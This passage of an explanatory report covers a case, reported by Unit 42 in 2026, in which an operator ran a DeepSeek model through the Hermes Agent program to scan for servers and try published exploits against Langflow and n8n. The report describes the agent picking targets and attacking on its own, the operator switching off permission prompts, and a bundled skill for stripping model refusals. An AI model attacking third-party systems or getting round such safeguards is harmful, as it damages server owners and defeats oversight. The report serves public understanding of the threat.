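# The Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek to run vulnerability exploits (reported July 2026)

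## What was reported in July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a Chinese-speaking person had set up an AI system to find vulnerable servers on the internet and attack them. The operator, who goes by the aliases knaithe and KnYuan, had connected a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model run commands on a computer, and sent it instructions over the messaging app Telegram. Unit 42 recovered the log of one working session, from May 2026. In that session the agent received a single instruction, chose its own targets and attack code, and targeted two products, but did not break into any system. The operator was also attacking servers by hand, using ordinary scripts and no agent. All the harm that Unit 42 could confirm came from those manual attacks,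 in which the operator stole data from three organisations and ran commands on eleven other systems.

Some of the press coverage does not clearly separate the agent's attacks from those run by hand. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* opens by saying that the operator used language models to compromise infrastructure in Asia. This overstates the findings, because the DeepSeek agent compromised nothing in the recovered session and Unit 42 could not verify whether any other model helped with the attacks that worked. The headline of Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) is also about the agent, though a later subheading attributes the results to the manual attacks.

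Nearly everything known about the case comes from Unit 42, which got its material because the agent accidentally exposed the operator's files to the internet. Journalists worked from Unit 42's report, though The Hacker News also looked up the operator's public profiles and asked Palo Alto Networks about an inconsistency in the number of victims. OpenAI's finding about an account it linked to the campaign also reached the public through Unit 42.

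### Vulnerabilities, CVE numbers and severity scores

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduces the standard definition, which requires that exploiting the weakness harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means an outsider can read what should be private, change what should stay fixed, or stop the system from working. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw. Some of the worst flaws let a stranger run commands on someone else's machine, and older versions of both products that the agent attacked in May had a flaw of this kind.

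Publicly known flaws carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The first flaw the agent tried to exploit was CVE-2026-33017, in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from CISA, the US agency that sponsors the numbering programme, describes how a flaw gets its number. After someone discovers a possible vulnerability, an authorised body assigns the identifier, then fills in a record with a description and at least one public reference. That body may be the software's maker, a research group or a company that runs rewards for bug reports.

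Attackers can read those records as easily as defenders can. Abdullahi (2026) reported in November that the year's CVE total had passed 100,000. Anyone facing a list that long needs a way to sort it, usually by severity first.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each flaw from 0 to 10. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* rates scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and scores of 9.0 or more as critical. Unit 42 lists eight CVE numbers in connection with the operator, but it counts seven vulnerabilities because one exploit combines two flaws. Seven of the eight flaws are critical, and the other, in the web server Apache Tomcat, is high at 7.5.

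In April 2026, NIST stopped routinely adding its own severity score to entries in the US government's vulnerability database. It now relies on the score from whoever assigned the vulnerability its CVE number. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026).

NIST says that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score, the figure people normally quote, describes the flaw itself and not any particular server. CVSS also has a component for local circumstances, but NIST does not supply it because it depends on who is running the software and how. A server can run a vulnerable version of a program and still lack the settings an exploit needs. The Langflow flaw scores 9.8, and the worse of the two flaws in n8n, the other product the agent attacked, scores the maximum 10.0. The agent failed with both because the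 servers it reached did not have the required settings.

### Patches, published exploits and zero-days

A patch is an update from the software's maker that removes the flaw. Until a patch exists, the people running the software can sometimes apply a workaround, a manual change that blocks the attack.

Security researchers often write a proof-of-concept exploit, code that demonstrates that a vulnerability can be used. CISA notes that researchers and product makers regularly exchange such code because it helps the makers develop patches. Publishing it can make attacks more likely, but publication alone does not mean that anyone has attacked or will. With a working proof of concept, an attacker can skip much of the skilled labour and look for servers that meet its conditions. The agent took this approach in May, using published code it downloaded for both products. It discovered no new flaw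 in either.

No patch can exist for a flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. NIST's *zero day attack* defines the term as an attack that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. Such flaws are called zero-days because the maker has had zero days to fix them. They are scarce and valuable, and nothing in Unit 42's report points to one. Every flaw the report lists has a CVE number, and n8n's makers had already fixed both n8n flaws on the list when the agent searched for servers still running old versions.

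Old flaws remain useful to attackers. *Whakataunga 5 Judgement 5*, an assessment by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, draws on an international analysis of the flaws that attackers used most in 2023. Attackers were still succeeding up to two years after the flaws were publicly disclosed. Most of the flaws had started out as zero-days, but the same techniques kept working after a fix came out because organisations had not installed it. The operator was exploiting this delay. An attacker can do so without original research, but needs a quick way to match published flaws to unpatched servers, and an agent can take over that kind of searching and checking.

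CISA also separates attempted from successful exploitation. In an attempt, the attacker launches code against a system but it doesn't work, for example because the system isn't vulnerable. In a successful exploitation, the attacker gains the ability to take unauthorised actions on the system. Scanning, which means probing servers to see what they run, counts as neither. By that standard, the agent's session consisted of a lot of scanning and some failed attempts, and all the confirmed successes came from the manual attacks.

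### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or contact a server by itself. An agent is a language model connected to a program that can do these things for it.

*Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, a May 2026 article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes the cycle. The program combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools, its stored notes and the conversation so far into one long text, which it sends to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool. If it returns a request, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer.

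Suppose someone tells an agent that a laptop is nearly full and asks what is taking up the space. The model first outputs a command to list the size of each folder. The program runs the command and returns the list, which includes a 180-gigabyte folder of videos. The model then outputs a command to list that folder's contents, but the computer returns an error because the folder belongs to another user's account. Given the error, the model instead requests a breakdown of the second-largest folder, which holds 40 gigabytes of old installation files. It then writes an answer naming both folders, and the loop ends.

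The user wrote one message. The model wrote the three commands and changed its approach after the second one failed. This loop doesn't depend on the task being harmless, and the recovered session followed much the same pattern: the model received one instruction, tried a line of attack that led nowhere, and switched to something else. Unit 42 calls the attack autonomous, meaning that the log shows no human input after the first message.

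Beyond the basic loop, Hermes Agent keeps notes on its user and on lessons from earlier jobs. It can also use "skills", which are files of instructions for a particular kind of task. Some skills come with the program, users can add their own, and the agent can write a new one after a long job that it judges successful. A user can set a goal and have a second model check after each answer whether the agent has reached it. If not, the agent carries on, up to a maximum number of turns. The program works with around 20 messaging services, so running it from Telegram was not unusual.

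### The companies and tools involved

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou founded by Liang Wenfeng. It became famous in 2025 with R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at what the company said was a fraction of the cost. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model*, reported for CNN that the company released a preview of R1's successor, V4, on 24 April 2026. DeepSeek promoted V4 for its ability to act as an agent and, as with its earlier models, made it openly available. The recovered session took place about two weeks after the release, but Unit 42 does not name the version the operator used. According to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, DeepSeek's second funding round raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, and the investors included Tencent and China Mobile.

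Nous Research, the maker of Hermes Agent, is an AI lab in New York that also publishes open models under the Hermes name. Its *Hermes Desktop* (2026) presents the agent as a general assistant that learns a user's projects and preferences over time. Hermes Agent spread quickly, and by May it had overtaken OpenClaw, the program that made such personal agents popular, on one public ranking of how much text agents process each day. Unit 42 does not suggest that Nous Research or DeepSeek knew about the campaign.

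FOFA is a Chinese search engine for devices and services that are reachable from the internet. Users can search for machines by the software they run, for example to count the servers in a country that run a certain program and get their addresses. During the session, FOFA returned 647,017 n8n systems worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. These figures count visible systems, most of which may not be vulnerable. Defenders need the same sort of information to find their own forgotten servers, and Palo Alto Networks sells a product for that purpose.

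Palo Alto Networks sells firewalls, software that protects individual computers, and help for organisations after a break-in. It therefore sells the defences that its own report recommends. Unit 42 points readers to the company's products and services in the opening summary and again, at greater length, at the end, including two services aimed specifically at AI-related threats. The company has another, smaller stake in the story: one of the eight flaws is in PAN-OS, the software that runs its firewalls. (The operator had copied some published code for that flaw. The code did not work, and Unit 42 found no sign that anyone had run it.)

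Unit 42 belongs to a company that does better when customers worry about such attacks. This does not make the log false, and Unit 42 says openly that the agent's attacks failed. But its specific observations, such as that the agent found no n8n server it could break into, deserve more trust than its interpretations, such as that "the margin of failure was narrow."

### Timeline

- **26 February 2026:** Nous Research launches Hermes Agent, according to the listing in Product Hunt's *Nous Research*.
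- **24 April 2026:** DeepSeek releases the preview of V4.
- **7 May 2026:** The agent works through the recovered session. This is the date in Unit 42's text; the caption of its diagram, as Infosecurity Magazine reproduced it, has 5 May.
- **30 July 2026:** Unit 42 publishes its report.
- **31 July 2026:** Press coverage begins, with articles in Infosecurity Magazine and The Hacker News. Help Net Security follows on 3 August.
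- **12 November 2026:** Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes a separate case, in which attackers using a different open-source agent framework, Cairn, did breach their targets.

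## How the operation was discovered and who ran it

### The open file server

Hermes Agent accidentally exposed the operation. While carrying out a command the operator had sent over Telegram, it started a simple file server on the operator's machine. Such a server is a quick way to move files between computers, but it makes everything in one folder available to anyone who connects. The usual precaution is to start it in a separate folder containing only the files to be shared. The agent started it in the operator's home directory, the main folder of a user's account, which put everything in the operator's workspace on the internet.

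Unit 42 found the server and could read:

- the settings of the operator's AI tools
- API keys, the password-like codes that let a program use an online service under someone's account
- exploit scripts
- lists of targets
- the history of commands entered on the machine
- logs of Hermes Agent working on its own.

Andy Piazza, a senior director at Unit 42, describes the discovery in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*. Piazza's team read the configuration files and the instructions the operator was passing to the models, and could see the operator "testing and trying various attacks". Investigators more often start from a victim's machines and have to infer what the attacker was thinking. Here they had the attacker's own records, including the model's written reasons for dropping one product and moving to another, which a history of typed commands would not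 have included.

Unit 42 presents this as a new kind of risk for attackers, because the automation built for the attacks also exposed them and left records that manual work would not have left. The point about records is convincing, but the exposure is less new, since people also leave folders open without AI. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes a public shared drive where researchers found thousands of screenshots from a small company that develops hacking tools. Exposed files also revealed a separate attack on Thailand's finance ministry, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*. Unit 42 does not give the wording of the Telegram command, so it is unclear whether the agent chose the home directory itself or the operator's message directed it there.

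Unit 42 also does not say when it found the server or how long the files stayed open. They were open "to anyone who looked," according to *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from the Regional Security Operations Center at the University of Texas at Austin, which helps Texas colleges and state agencies with security. Other people may have copied the files, but nobody has publicly reported it.

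The operator was careful in other ways, which is one reason to believe the exposure was a mistake. They emptied folders of exploit code after using them and set Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, not to save its conversations on the machine. They also routed traffic from Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through an outside proxy service, which makes connections harder to trace. They used a proxy again when they returned to a Malaysian government body they had already attacked.

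These precautions hid the operator from American AI companies and at least one victim, but they did not protect the files on the operator's own machine once the agent had opened the folder containing them.

### What the files leave out

Unit 42 mentions more than one autonomous campaign but describes only one session in detail, from 7 May. The recovered data ends after the agent's failed attempts on n8n. The agent may have stopped there or continued in a part of the log that Unit 42 never obtained.

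UT Austin RSOC calls this a "full session log" and writes that the operator sent one instruction and "walked away". Unit 42 is more cautious and says it was unable to recover any input from the operator beyond the initial task. The operator may well have sent nothing else, but nobody can tell from this log whether they were watching the agent's progress or stepped in after the data ends.

Unit 42 cannot show that the operator used Codex in any of the successful attacks, because the Codex conversations are missing. The best-documented AI activity in the case is a session that failed, and there is no AI record of the attacks that did harm. However, the operator had marked the folders where they developed exploits as trusted, which gave Codex full access to read, change and run the code inside. Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks "notable".

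OpenAI may know more, because the setting that stopped Codex from storing its responses on the operator's machine did not affect what OpenAI's safety systems keep. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had already disabled an account it believes is linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. If OpenAI is right about whose account it was, this is the closest thing to an independent detection of the operator.

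Unit 42 also found evidence that the operator had run an exploit against a batch of machines listed in a single file. The operator deleted the file before Unit 42 could analyse it, so nobody outside the operation knows how many machines it listed or whether any of the attacks worked. Unit 42's counts of targets (more than 460) and victims may therefore be too low.

Unit 42 is also unsure how the operator got the exploit code for each flaw. It thinks the operator either fetched the code by hand or had Hermes Agent download it from public sources. This makes the two kinds of attack slightly harder to separate, since the agent could have downloaded some of the code that the operator then used by hand.

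No second team is known to have examined the files. Unit 42 shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange intelligence, but no other member is known to have published its own analysis. Outsiders can check the vulnerabilities and their fixes, which are on public record, and The Hacker News found profiles under the operator's aliases, but they have to rely on Unit 42's account of the log and the list of victims.

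The press coverage does not independently verify the findings, and some articles introduce errors. For example, *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026), from the American security advisory firm IANS, says the agent stole login data from three systems, but Unit 42 attributes those thefts to the operator working by hand.

### Statements since the report

Unit 42 seems to have corrected its report after publishing it. On 31 July The Hacker News pointed out that the report contradicted itself. Unit 42 had described data theft from three organisations and commands run on 11 other systems, but later wrote that it could confirm only three successfully exploited targets in the whole operation. IT Brew and UT Austin RSOC also give the total as three. The matching passage on Unit 42's page now includes the three thefts and the 11 other systems.

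No later statement by Unit 42 about this case is known, apart from Piazza's remarks to journalists. Unit 42's list of articles from 15 October to 12 November 2026 includes other cases of attackers using AI, but none of the titles indicates a follow-up to this one.

DeepSeek, Nous Research and the operator do not appear to have commented either. Reports in The Hacker News, Infosecurity Magazine, IT Brew and Cybersecurity Dive include no response from any of them. DeepSeek did not reply when Bloomberg asked in August for comment on research by TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, into other Chinese hackers who use DeepSeek's models.

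### Attribution

Unit 42 places the operator in Zhuhai, a city on China's southern coast, next to Macau. It describes them as an opportunistic user of exploits and a "self-described binary security researcher". Such researchers look for flaws in finished programs, usually without access to the source code. Many people do this work legally, for security companies or for rewards from software makers. The work takes considerable skill, but the agent's session in May did not require any of it.

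To support this assessment, Unit 42 points to the operator's activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, particularly a project called 1DayNews. The name presumably plays on "zero-day", since security researchers call a flaw a one-day once it is public. 1DayNews is an automated service that gathers announcements from 17 sources about flaws that let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Most of the sources are companies that make equipment for the edge of an organisation's network, such as firewalls. A DeepSeek model picks out the flaws that look exploitable, and the service sends alerts about them over Telegram.

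Defenders can use a service like this as easily as attackers can, to learn within minutes that one of their firewalls has a serious flaw, so running it is no evidence of a crime. Its similarities to the campaign connect the two. The operator used DeepSeek and Telegram for both, and both depend on recently disclosed flaws. Several of the products on Unit 42's list for the campaign also sit at the edge of a network, including Citrix NetScaler, which controls access to an organisation's applications, and Palo Alto Networks' own firewalls.

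DeepSeek and Telegram are widely used, so the resemblance would be weak evidence on its own. Unit 42 does not claim that 1DayNews supplied the targets or exploits for any of the attacks. In the recovered session, the agent searched for published exploit code itself.

The Hacker News checked the public profiles and found that the GitHub account displays both aliases. The author of an older blog with the same handle claims to work in binary security and to be based in Zhuhai. The Hacker News concluded that this material is consistent with Unit 42's assessment but does not independently verify it. The profiles do not establish the operator's legal identity or any connection to a state.

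This caution is justified because the two accounts may share a source. Unit 42's phrase "self-described" suggests that it took the profession, and perhaps the city, from the same profiles the journalists read. If so, the two accounts do not independently confirm each other. Unit 42 has not explained how it tied the exposed server to the aliases. Nothing suggests that someone else borrowed the handle, but outsiders cannot rule it out from the published evidence.

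Unit 42's researchers believe the operator worked independently of any state-supported group, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. IANS likewise describes the operator as probably a lone individual. The choice of targets gives this view some support. The agent targeted systems inside China, indiscriminately in Unit 42's judgement, which would be odd for hackers working for the Chinese government. The confirmed victims were in three countries and several sectors, with no obvious theme.

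The operator attacked the Malaysian government body over several days, adjusted the exploit and took more trouble to stay hidden. Unit 42 sees more deliberate intent there than in the agent's attacks. Even a persistent attack on a government system is weak evidence of state-sponsored espionage, because criminals also break into such systems. Piazza told Cybersecurity Dive that Unit 42 did not know whether "that targeting was intentional or simply a random list of targets", but the article does not make clear which targets Piazza meant.

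Both state-linked and independent attackers use DeepSeek, so its use here does not help establish whether the hacker had state links. According to NDTV, TeamT5 has obtained scripts and logs that show hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations.

The same story also shows why it can be hard to tell whether a hacker is independent, because a private developer can end up serving a state without belonging to it. The company whose screenshots researchers found on the shared drive had about ten employees and sold its tools to at least four hacking groups. The activity of one of those groups overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. Nobody has published evidence that the operator sold tools or access to anyone. But UT Austin RSOC's flat statement that the operator is "not a state program"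 is firmer than the evidence allows, and Unit 42's researchers say only that they believe this.

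## How DeepSeek, the agent software and the operator worked together

The operator built little of the system. They typed a task into Telegram, and Hermes Agent, running on their machine, carried it out, using a DeepSeek model to make each decision. The agent could search FOFA for servers through a connector, a small program that links an agent to an outside service.

### The division of labour

Unit 42 credits DeepSeek with the work that required judgement: assessing vulnerabilities, choosing targets, writing code and deciding what to do next. The exploits in the recovered session were other people's published code, so any code DeepSeek wrote there was presumably for finding and checking servers. Hermes Agent gave the model a command line, the Telegram link and a store of skills, and kept the cycle going with nobody at the keyboard.

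Accounts of the case credit the same step sometimes to DeepSeek and sometimes to Hermes Agent. In Unit 42's summary, for instance, Hermes Agent looks for a new vulnerability after the first attack fails, while in the detailed account DeepSeek does. Both are right, since DeepSeek chose the search and Hermes Agent carried it out. Hermes Agent also started the file server that accidentally exposed the operator's files, but DeepSeek most likely wrote the command to start it, because Hermes Agent runs the commands that DeepSeek gives it.

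The connector for the FOFA search engine uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking tools to AI systems. It let the agent search FOFA, prepare scans for known flaws and translate plain-language requests into FOFA's query language. The translation runs on DeepSeek. The operator also had a separate skill and script for FOFA searches, and Unit 42 does not say whether the agent used these or the connector in May.

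Unit 42 calls the Telegram link "command and control", a term that usually means the channel attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. Here the link only connected the operator to their own agent.

### What Hermes Agent is for

According to the main page of its documentation, Nous Research's Hermes Agent can run for long periods on a remote computer. A five-dollar rented server is enough, because the model can run elsewhere. The user can send instructions from a phone, schedule recurring jobs, and have the agent split a large job among several helper agents. An office worker might use it to summarise the night's emails every morning.

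The program works with any compatible model service, so the operator could connect it to DeepSeek without special modification. Nous Research publishes it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. The company says in *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* that the program sends it no usage data. If so, Nous Research could not see what the operator was doing and had no account to close.

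Hermes Agent differs from an ordinary chatbot mainly in that it saves reusable procedures, called skills. Nous Research's *Skills System* explains that a skill sets out when to use a procedure, the steps, the known pitfalls and how to check the result. The agent starts with a list of skill names and short descriptions, and loads the full text only when a task needs it. It can write a new skill after finishing a long job, getting past an error or taking a correction from its user, and by default it saves the skill without asking.

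Suppose the agent has to publish a company newsletter and fails twice because the images are too large. Once it succeeds, it can save the working steps with a warning about image size. Next month it starts from those steps and avoids the same mistake.

The agent's memory holds facts, such as which software a machine runs or how the user likes reports written. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* describes two small files, one for the agent's own notes and one about the user, that together hold fewer than 3,600 characters. The program adds both to the model's instructions at the start of each session. The agent can also search its past conversations for details the notes leave out. On Telegram, a session lasts until the user starts a new one, even if the machine restarts, so the program adds notes saved during a session to the instructions only when the next one starts.

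Repeated sessions do not change the DeepSeek model. They only add text stored on the user's machine.

### Permission prompts and the provider's safeguards

An agent with a command line can do serious damage by mistake, so Hermes Agent checks each command against a list of risky types. Nous Research's *Security* sets out the list, which includes deleting whole folders, overwriting system settings and erasing database tables. When a command matches, the program can hold it until the user approves. On Telegram, the request arrives as a message with buttons, and the program blocks the command if the user doesn't answer in time.

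In April 2026, according to a copy of the documentation on Mintlify, the program by default prompted the user about every flagged command. By August, the default was for a second model to assess the risk first. It approved minor cases, refused clearly dangerous ones and referred the rest to the user.

These permission checks run on the user's own machine, and the user can turn most of them off, although the program still refuses a few catastrophic commands, such as wiping a disk. Nous Research says its rules for blocking commands guard against an "honest-but-wrong agent". The checks protect users from their own agent's mistakes but do very little to protect a stranger whose server the user wants to attack, because the attacker can approve the command when prompted.

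Removing the checks probably let the operator work faster. Nous Research's list of risky commands includes some common ways of running short scripts, so an agent with the prompts on might have stopped repeatedly to wait for an answer. Keeping the prompts on might not have prevented the leak, however, because the list does not include starting a file server, though it may have been different in May.

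Unit 42 says that the operator removed client-side permissions from four AI tools, including Hermes Agent. But its table lists no specific change to Hermes Agent, only the remark that the framework has "no built-in safety layer". If the remark means that Hermes Agent had no permission prompts, it conflicts with the documentation, which shows that they existed in April. The remark is more accurate if it means that the program doesn't check whether a task would harm other people.

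Xakep's *Китайский хакер использовал DeepSeek для проведения автономных атак* (2026), a report in the Russian security press, says that the agent could run even dangerous commands without asking the operator. Unit 42's table lists such a setting for Qwen Code, another of the four tools, so Xakep may have confused the two. Still, the log is consistent with Xakep's version, since approving a command would count as input and Unit 42 recovered no operator input after the first message.

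The operator could turn off a prompt because it was part of a program on their own machine. They did not control DeepSeek's servers, where the agent had to send a request for each decision. A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse some requests, monitor the traffic and close accounts. Unit 42 notes that the operator's changes did not affect these provider-side safeguards.

If a user tells an agent to delete a colleague's files and the model returns a delete command, a permission prompt may still stop it unless prompts are turned off. If the model refuses, there is no command to block, so the prompt setting makes no difference.

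The operator's collection included a skill, supplied with Hermes Agent, for getting language models to drop their refusals. Unit 42 lists the skill as available but does not say that the agent used it in May. Even if the skill had worked, DeepSeek would still have received the requests and could have closed the account. Nobody has reported whether DeepSeek noticed the activity.

### Which DeepSeek model the agent used

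Although Unit 42 does not name the version, it says that the agent connected directly to DeepSeek's own service, which leaves two likely candidates.

DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4 on 24 April in two versions, the large V4-Pro and the smaller, cheaper V4-Flash. It also redirected requests for its two older model names to V4-Flash. The session on 7 May therefore almost certainly ran on a V4 model, even if the operator had set everything up before the release and changed nothing afterward. If that model was V4-Pro, it was a preview version, because DeepSeek (2026) didn't announce the general release until August.

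V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 49 billion of them at a time. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek said the smaller model matched the larger one on simple agent tasks but only came close in reasoning. Without knowing which model the operator used, it is hard to say whether the agent's performance reflects the best DeepSeek offered in May.

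Either model was cheap to use. In early July, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4-Pro at $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At those prices, a session that sent 10 million tokens and received 100,000 back would cost about $4.44, before any discount for repeated text. The same session on V4-Flash would cost about $1.43.

### Lasting infrastructure or a personal workbench

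Unit 42 concludes that the operator assembled "persistent AI offensive infrastructure" and did not just use AI tools one at a time. It says that the operator designed the system to keep successful procedures and reuse them in later sessions. Most of the parts came from other people:

| Part | What it did | Where it came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek model | Made decisions and wrote code | DeepSeek's paid service |
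| Hermes Agent | Ran commands, stored skills and memory, linked to Telegram | Free software from Nous Research |
| FOFA connector | Searched for servers and prepared scans | Free open-source software |
| Skill aimed at refusals | Offered a way to make models more compliant | Supplied with Hermes Agent |
| Proxy | Made traffic from Codex and Claude Code harder to trace | Outside service |
| FOFA skill and script | Told DeepSeek how to search for servers | Custom |
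| Web-terminal skill | Gave a procedure for attacking command lines left open on the web without a login | Custom |

The operator contributed only two skills, a script and the work of joining the parts together. Even the skills may not be entirely the operator's work, because Hermes Agent can write skills itself and Unit 42, which calls these two custom, does not say who drafted them. Adding skills is also a normal way to use the program. In May, Nous Research's *Skills Hub* listed 691, including 521 from the community.

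Unit 42 is right that this was more than casual use of a chatbot. A chatbot user would have to run any code themselves, but this operator's agent could act on DeepSeek's answers. The operator also had a connection to a search engine for finding targets and a set of attack procedures saved for the next job, which let them start another attack with one message instead of explaining the task again.

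Less evidence supports the stronger claim about keeping and reusing successful procedures. Hermes Agent keeps skills and memory for everyone who installs it, so their presence is weak evidence of what the operator designed. In the recovered session, the agent had no successful attack to learn from. Unit 42 has not published the contents of the memory files or shown that the agent used a skill from one session in a later one. It also reports no scheduled attacks, though The Hacker News confirmed from the documentation that Hermes Agent can run scheduled tasks unattended.

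The setup Unit 42 found was also less sturdy than "infrastructure" suggests. The agent shared a home directory with the operator's own files, and a single careless command exposed all of it. The operator was still trying out other AI tools. "Reusable personal workbench" is a better description, and it fits Piazza's general remark to IT Brew that the people behind AI attacks are "still trying to figure it out".

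## What the agent did in the recovered session

Unit 42 has not published the wording of the operator's one Telegram instruction, so it isn't clear how much the operator decided in advance. The message may have named a product or a country, or only asked for vulnerable servers. According to the log, the agent then tried to exploit Langflow, searched for a better target, and tried to exploit n8n.

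Unit 42 gives two dates for the session, 5 May and 7 May. Both could be right, since a Telegram session in Hermes Agent can last for days, but one could equally be a typo.

### The attempt on Langflow

A shop could use Langflow, the AI workflow tool, to build an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and drafts replies. The server running that assistant needs keys to the shop's other systems, which makes the server worth attacking.

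Users can make a Langflow workflow public so visitors can run it without logging in. NIST (2026) explains that in versions before 1.9.0, a visitor could also submit their own code in place of the stored workflow, and the server would run it without restrictions. This flaw is CVE-2026-33017.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the advisory for the Langflow flaw to 17 March. The security company Sysdig caught the first attempts to exploit it on its decoy servers within 20 hours of disclosure, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*. On 25 March CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use and set a deadline of 8 April for fixing it. Some of the attacks succeeded, and attackers were collecting API keys and other sensitive data, according to *PT-2026-25992*, an entry in the database of the Russian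 security company Positive Technologies. By the time of the session, the flaw had been public for about seven weeks.

The agent downloaded a published exploit, got a list of 84 Langflow servers from FOFA and ran the exploit's own scanner on them. The scan found one server running version 1.3.4, which is far older than the fixed version. The exploit works only if the server logs visitors in automatically or has a public workflow that the attacker can identify. This server met neither condition, so the attack failed. Help Net Security's description of the server as "potentially vulnerable" is therefore more accurate than Unit 42's, which calls it vulnerable.

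Positive Technologies recommends that server owners who cannot update yet switch off both features. This server's owner had not installed the updates but, deliberately or not, had both features switched off.

The model then wrote a short note to itself in which it described the attempt as stuck, estimated the number of exploitable Langflow systems as "probably 0" and proposed looking for a flaw in something more widely used. The note also refers to "all three" Langflow systems, although Unit 42 reports only one vulnerable server. Unit 42 does not explain the difference, but perhaps the agent examined three servers closely and could confirm an old version on only one. The difference does not affect the outcome.

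### The choice of n8n

To find something bigger, the agent used FOFA to count the systems online in each of ten product families, which Unit 42 does not name. It then searched GitHub for published exploits of flaws with 2026 CVE numbers and sorted them by stars, which work as public bookmarks. An exploit for n8n had 258 stars, and the flaw it was named for had the maximum severity score of 10.0.

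n8n is a program for automating routine work across different services. It connects to more than 400 of them, as Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in n8n to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, notes. A sales team might use it to copy each new enquiry from a web form into the customer database and send a thank-you email. An attacker who takes over an n8n server may therefore get the passwords and keys for everything it connects to. Researchers at the security company Cyera warned in January that these could include logins for Salesforce, Amazon's cloud service and OpenAI, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

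n8n was a sensible target, but the model's reasons for choosing this particular exploit were weaker. In its note, the model called the exploit "extremely promising" and took the large number of stars as a sign that attackers were using it widely. Stars mostly measure interest, though. Defenders and students bookmark exploits too, and a high severity score attracts attention whether or not the attack works on real servers.

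The public record before May does not support the model's guess. The exploit was for CVE-2026-21858. The flaw's official entry on the CVE list, which is run by the American non-profit MITRE, is *n8n Vulnerable to Unauthenticated File Access via Improper Webhook Request Handling* (MITRE, 2026). It includes a CISA assessment from 8 January that found no exploitation. In March, CISA added a different n8n flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this was the first n8n flaw in the catalogue, so CVE-2026-21858 was not yet listed.

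One early report suggests attacks, but it is ambiguous. *Critical Vulnerability in n8n (CVE-2026-21858) affects Hosts in Bangladesh* (2026), from the Bangladeshi government's incident response team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, counts 35 addresses that were either running exploitable copies of n8n or showing signs of exploitation. It does not give separate figures for the two groups.

The agent had moved from a flaw with confirmed attacks to one with hardly any on record. Giving up on Langflow still made sense, because the agent had checked the servers on its list and found no way in.

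The only known result of this search was n8n. Unit 42 says in its opening summary that the research led the agent to all seven vulnerabilities in the report, but the agent had tried Langflow before the search began, and Unit 42 attributes five of the others in its table to the operator working by hand.

### The two n8n flaws

The n8n exploit combines two flaws to give an outsider control of the server. The first, CVE-2026-21858, lets someone without an account read files on the server. The exploit uses it to gain the access of a logged-in user, which the second flaw, CVE-2025-68613, requires to run commands there.

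n8n (2026) learned of the file-reading flaw in November 2025 and released a fix, version 1.121.0, on 18 November. It did not announce the flaw until January. The company says it wanted to give customers time to update first and to reduce the risk of widespread attacks. By the day of the session, the fix had been available for more than five months and the flaw had been public for four.

The other flaw is in the part of n8n that evaluates expressions, the small formulas users put in their workflows. Intel 471, a threat intelligence company, gives the example of one that fills in a customer's name in an email. n8n did not properly isolate these formulas from the rest of the server, so a logged-in user could write one that ran commands. MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Expression Injection* (2025) appeared on 19 December 2025, and n8n versions 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0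 fix the flaw.

Version 1.121.0 fixes the file-reading flaw but not the other one. The earliest version that fixes both is 1.121.1, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026).

Attackers were already using the second flaw before May. CISA added it to its catalogue on 11 March, and MITRE's entry links to a February report by the internet company Akamai about Zerobot, malware that targets n8n. But using this flaw requires a login, which the agent didn't have, so the exploit depended on the file-reading flaw.

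### How 647,017 systems became none

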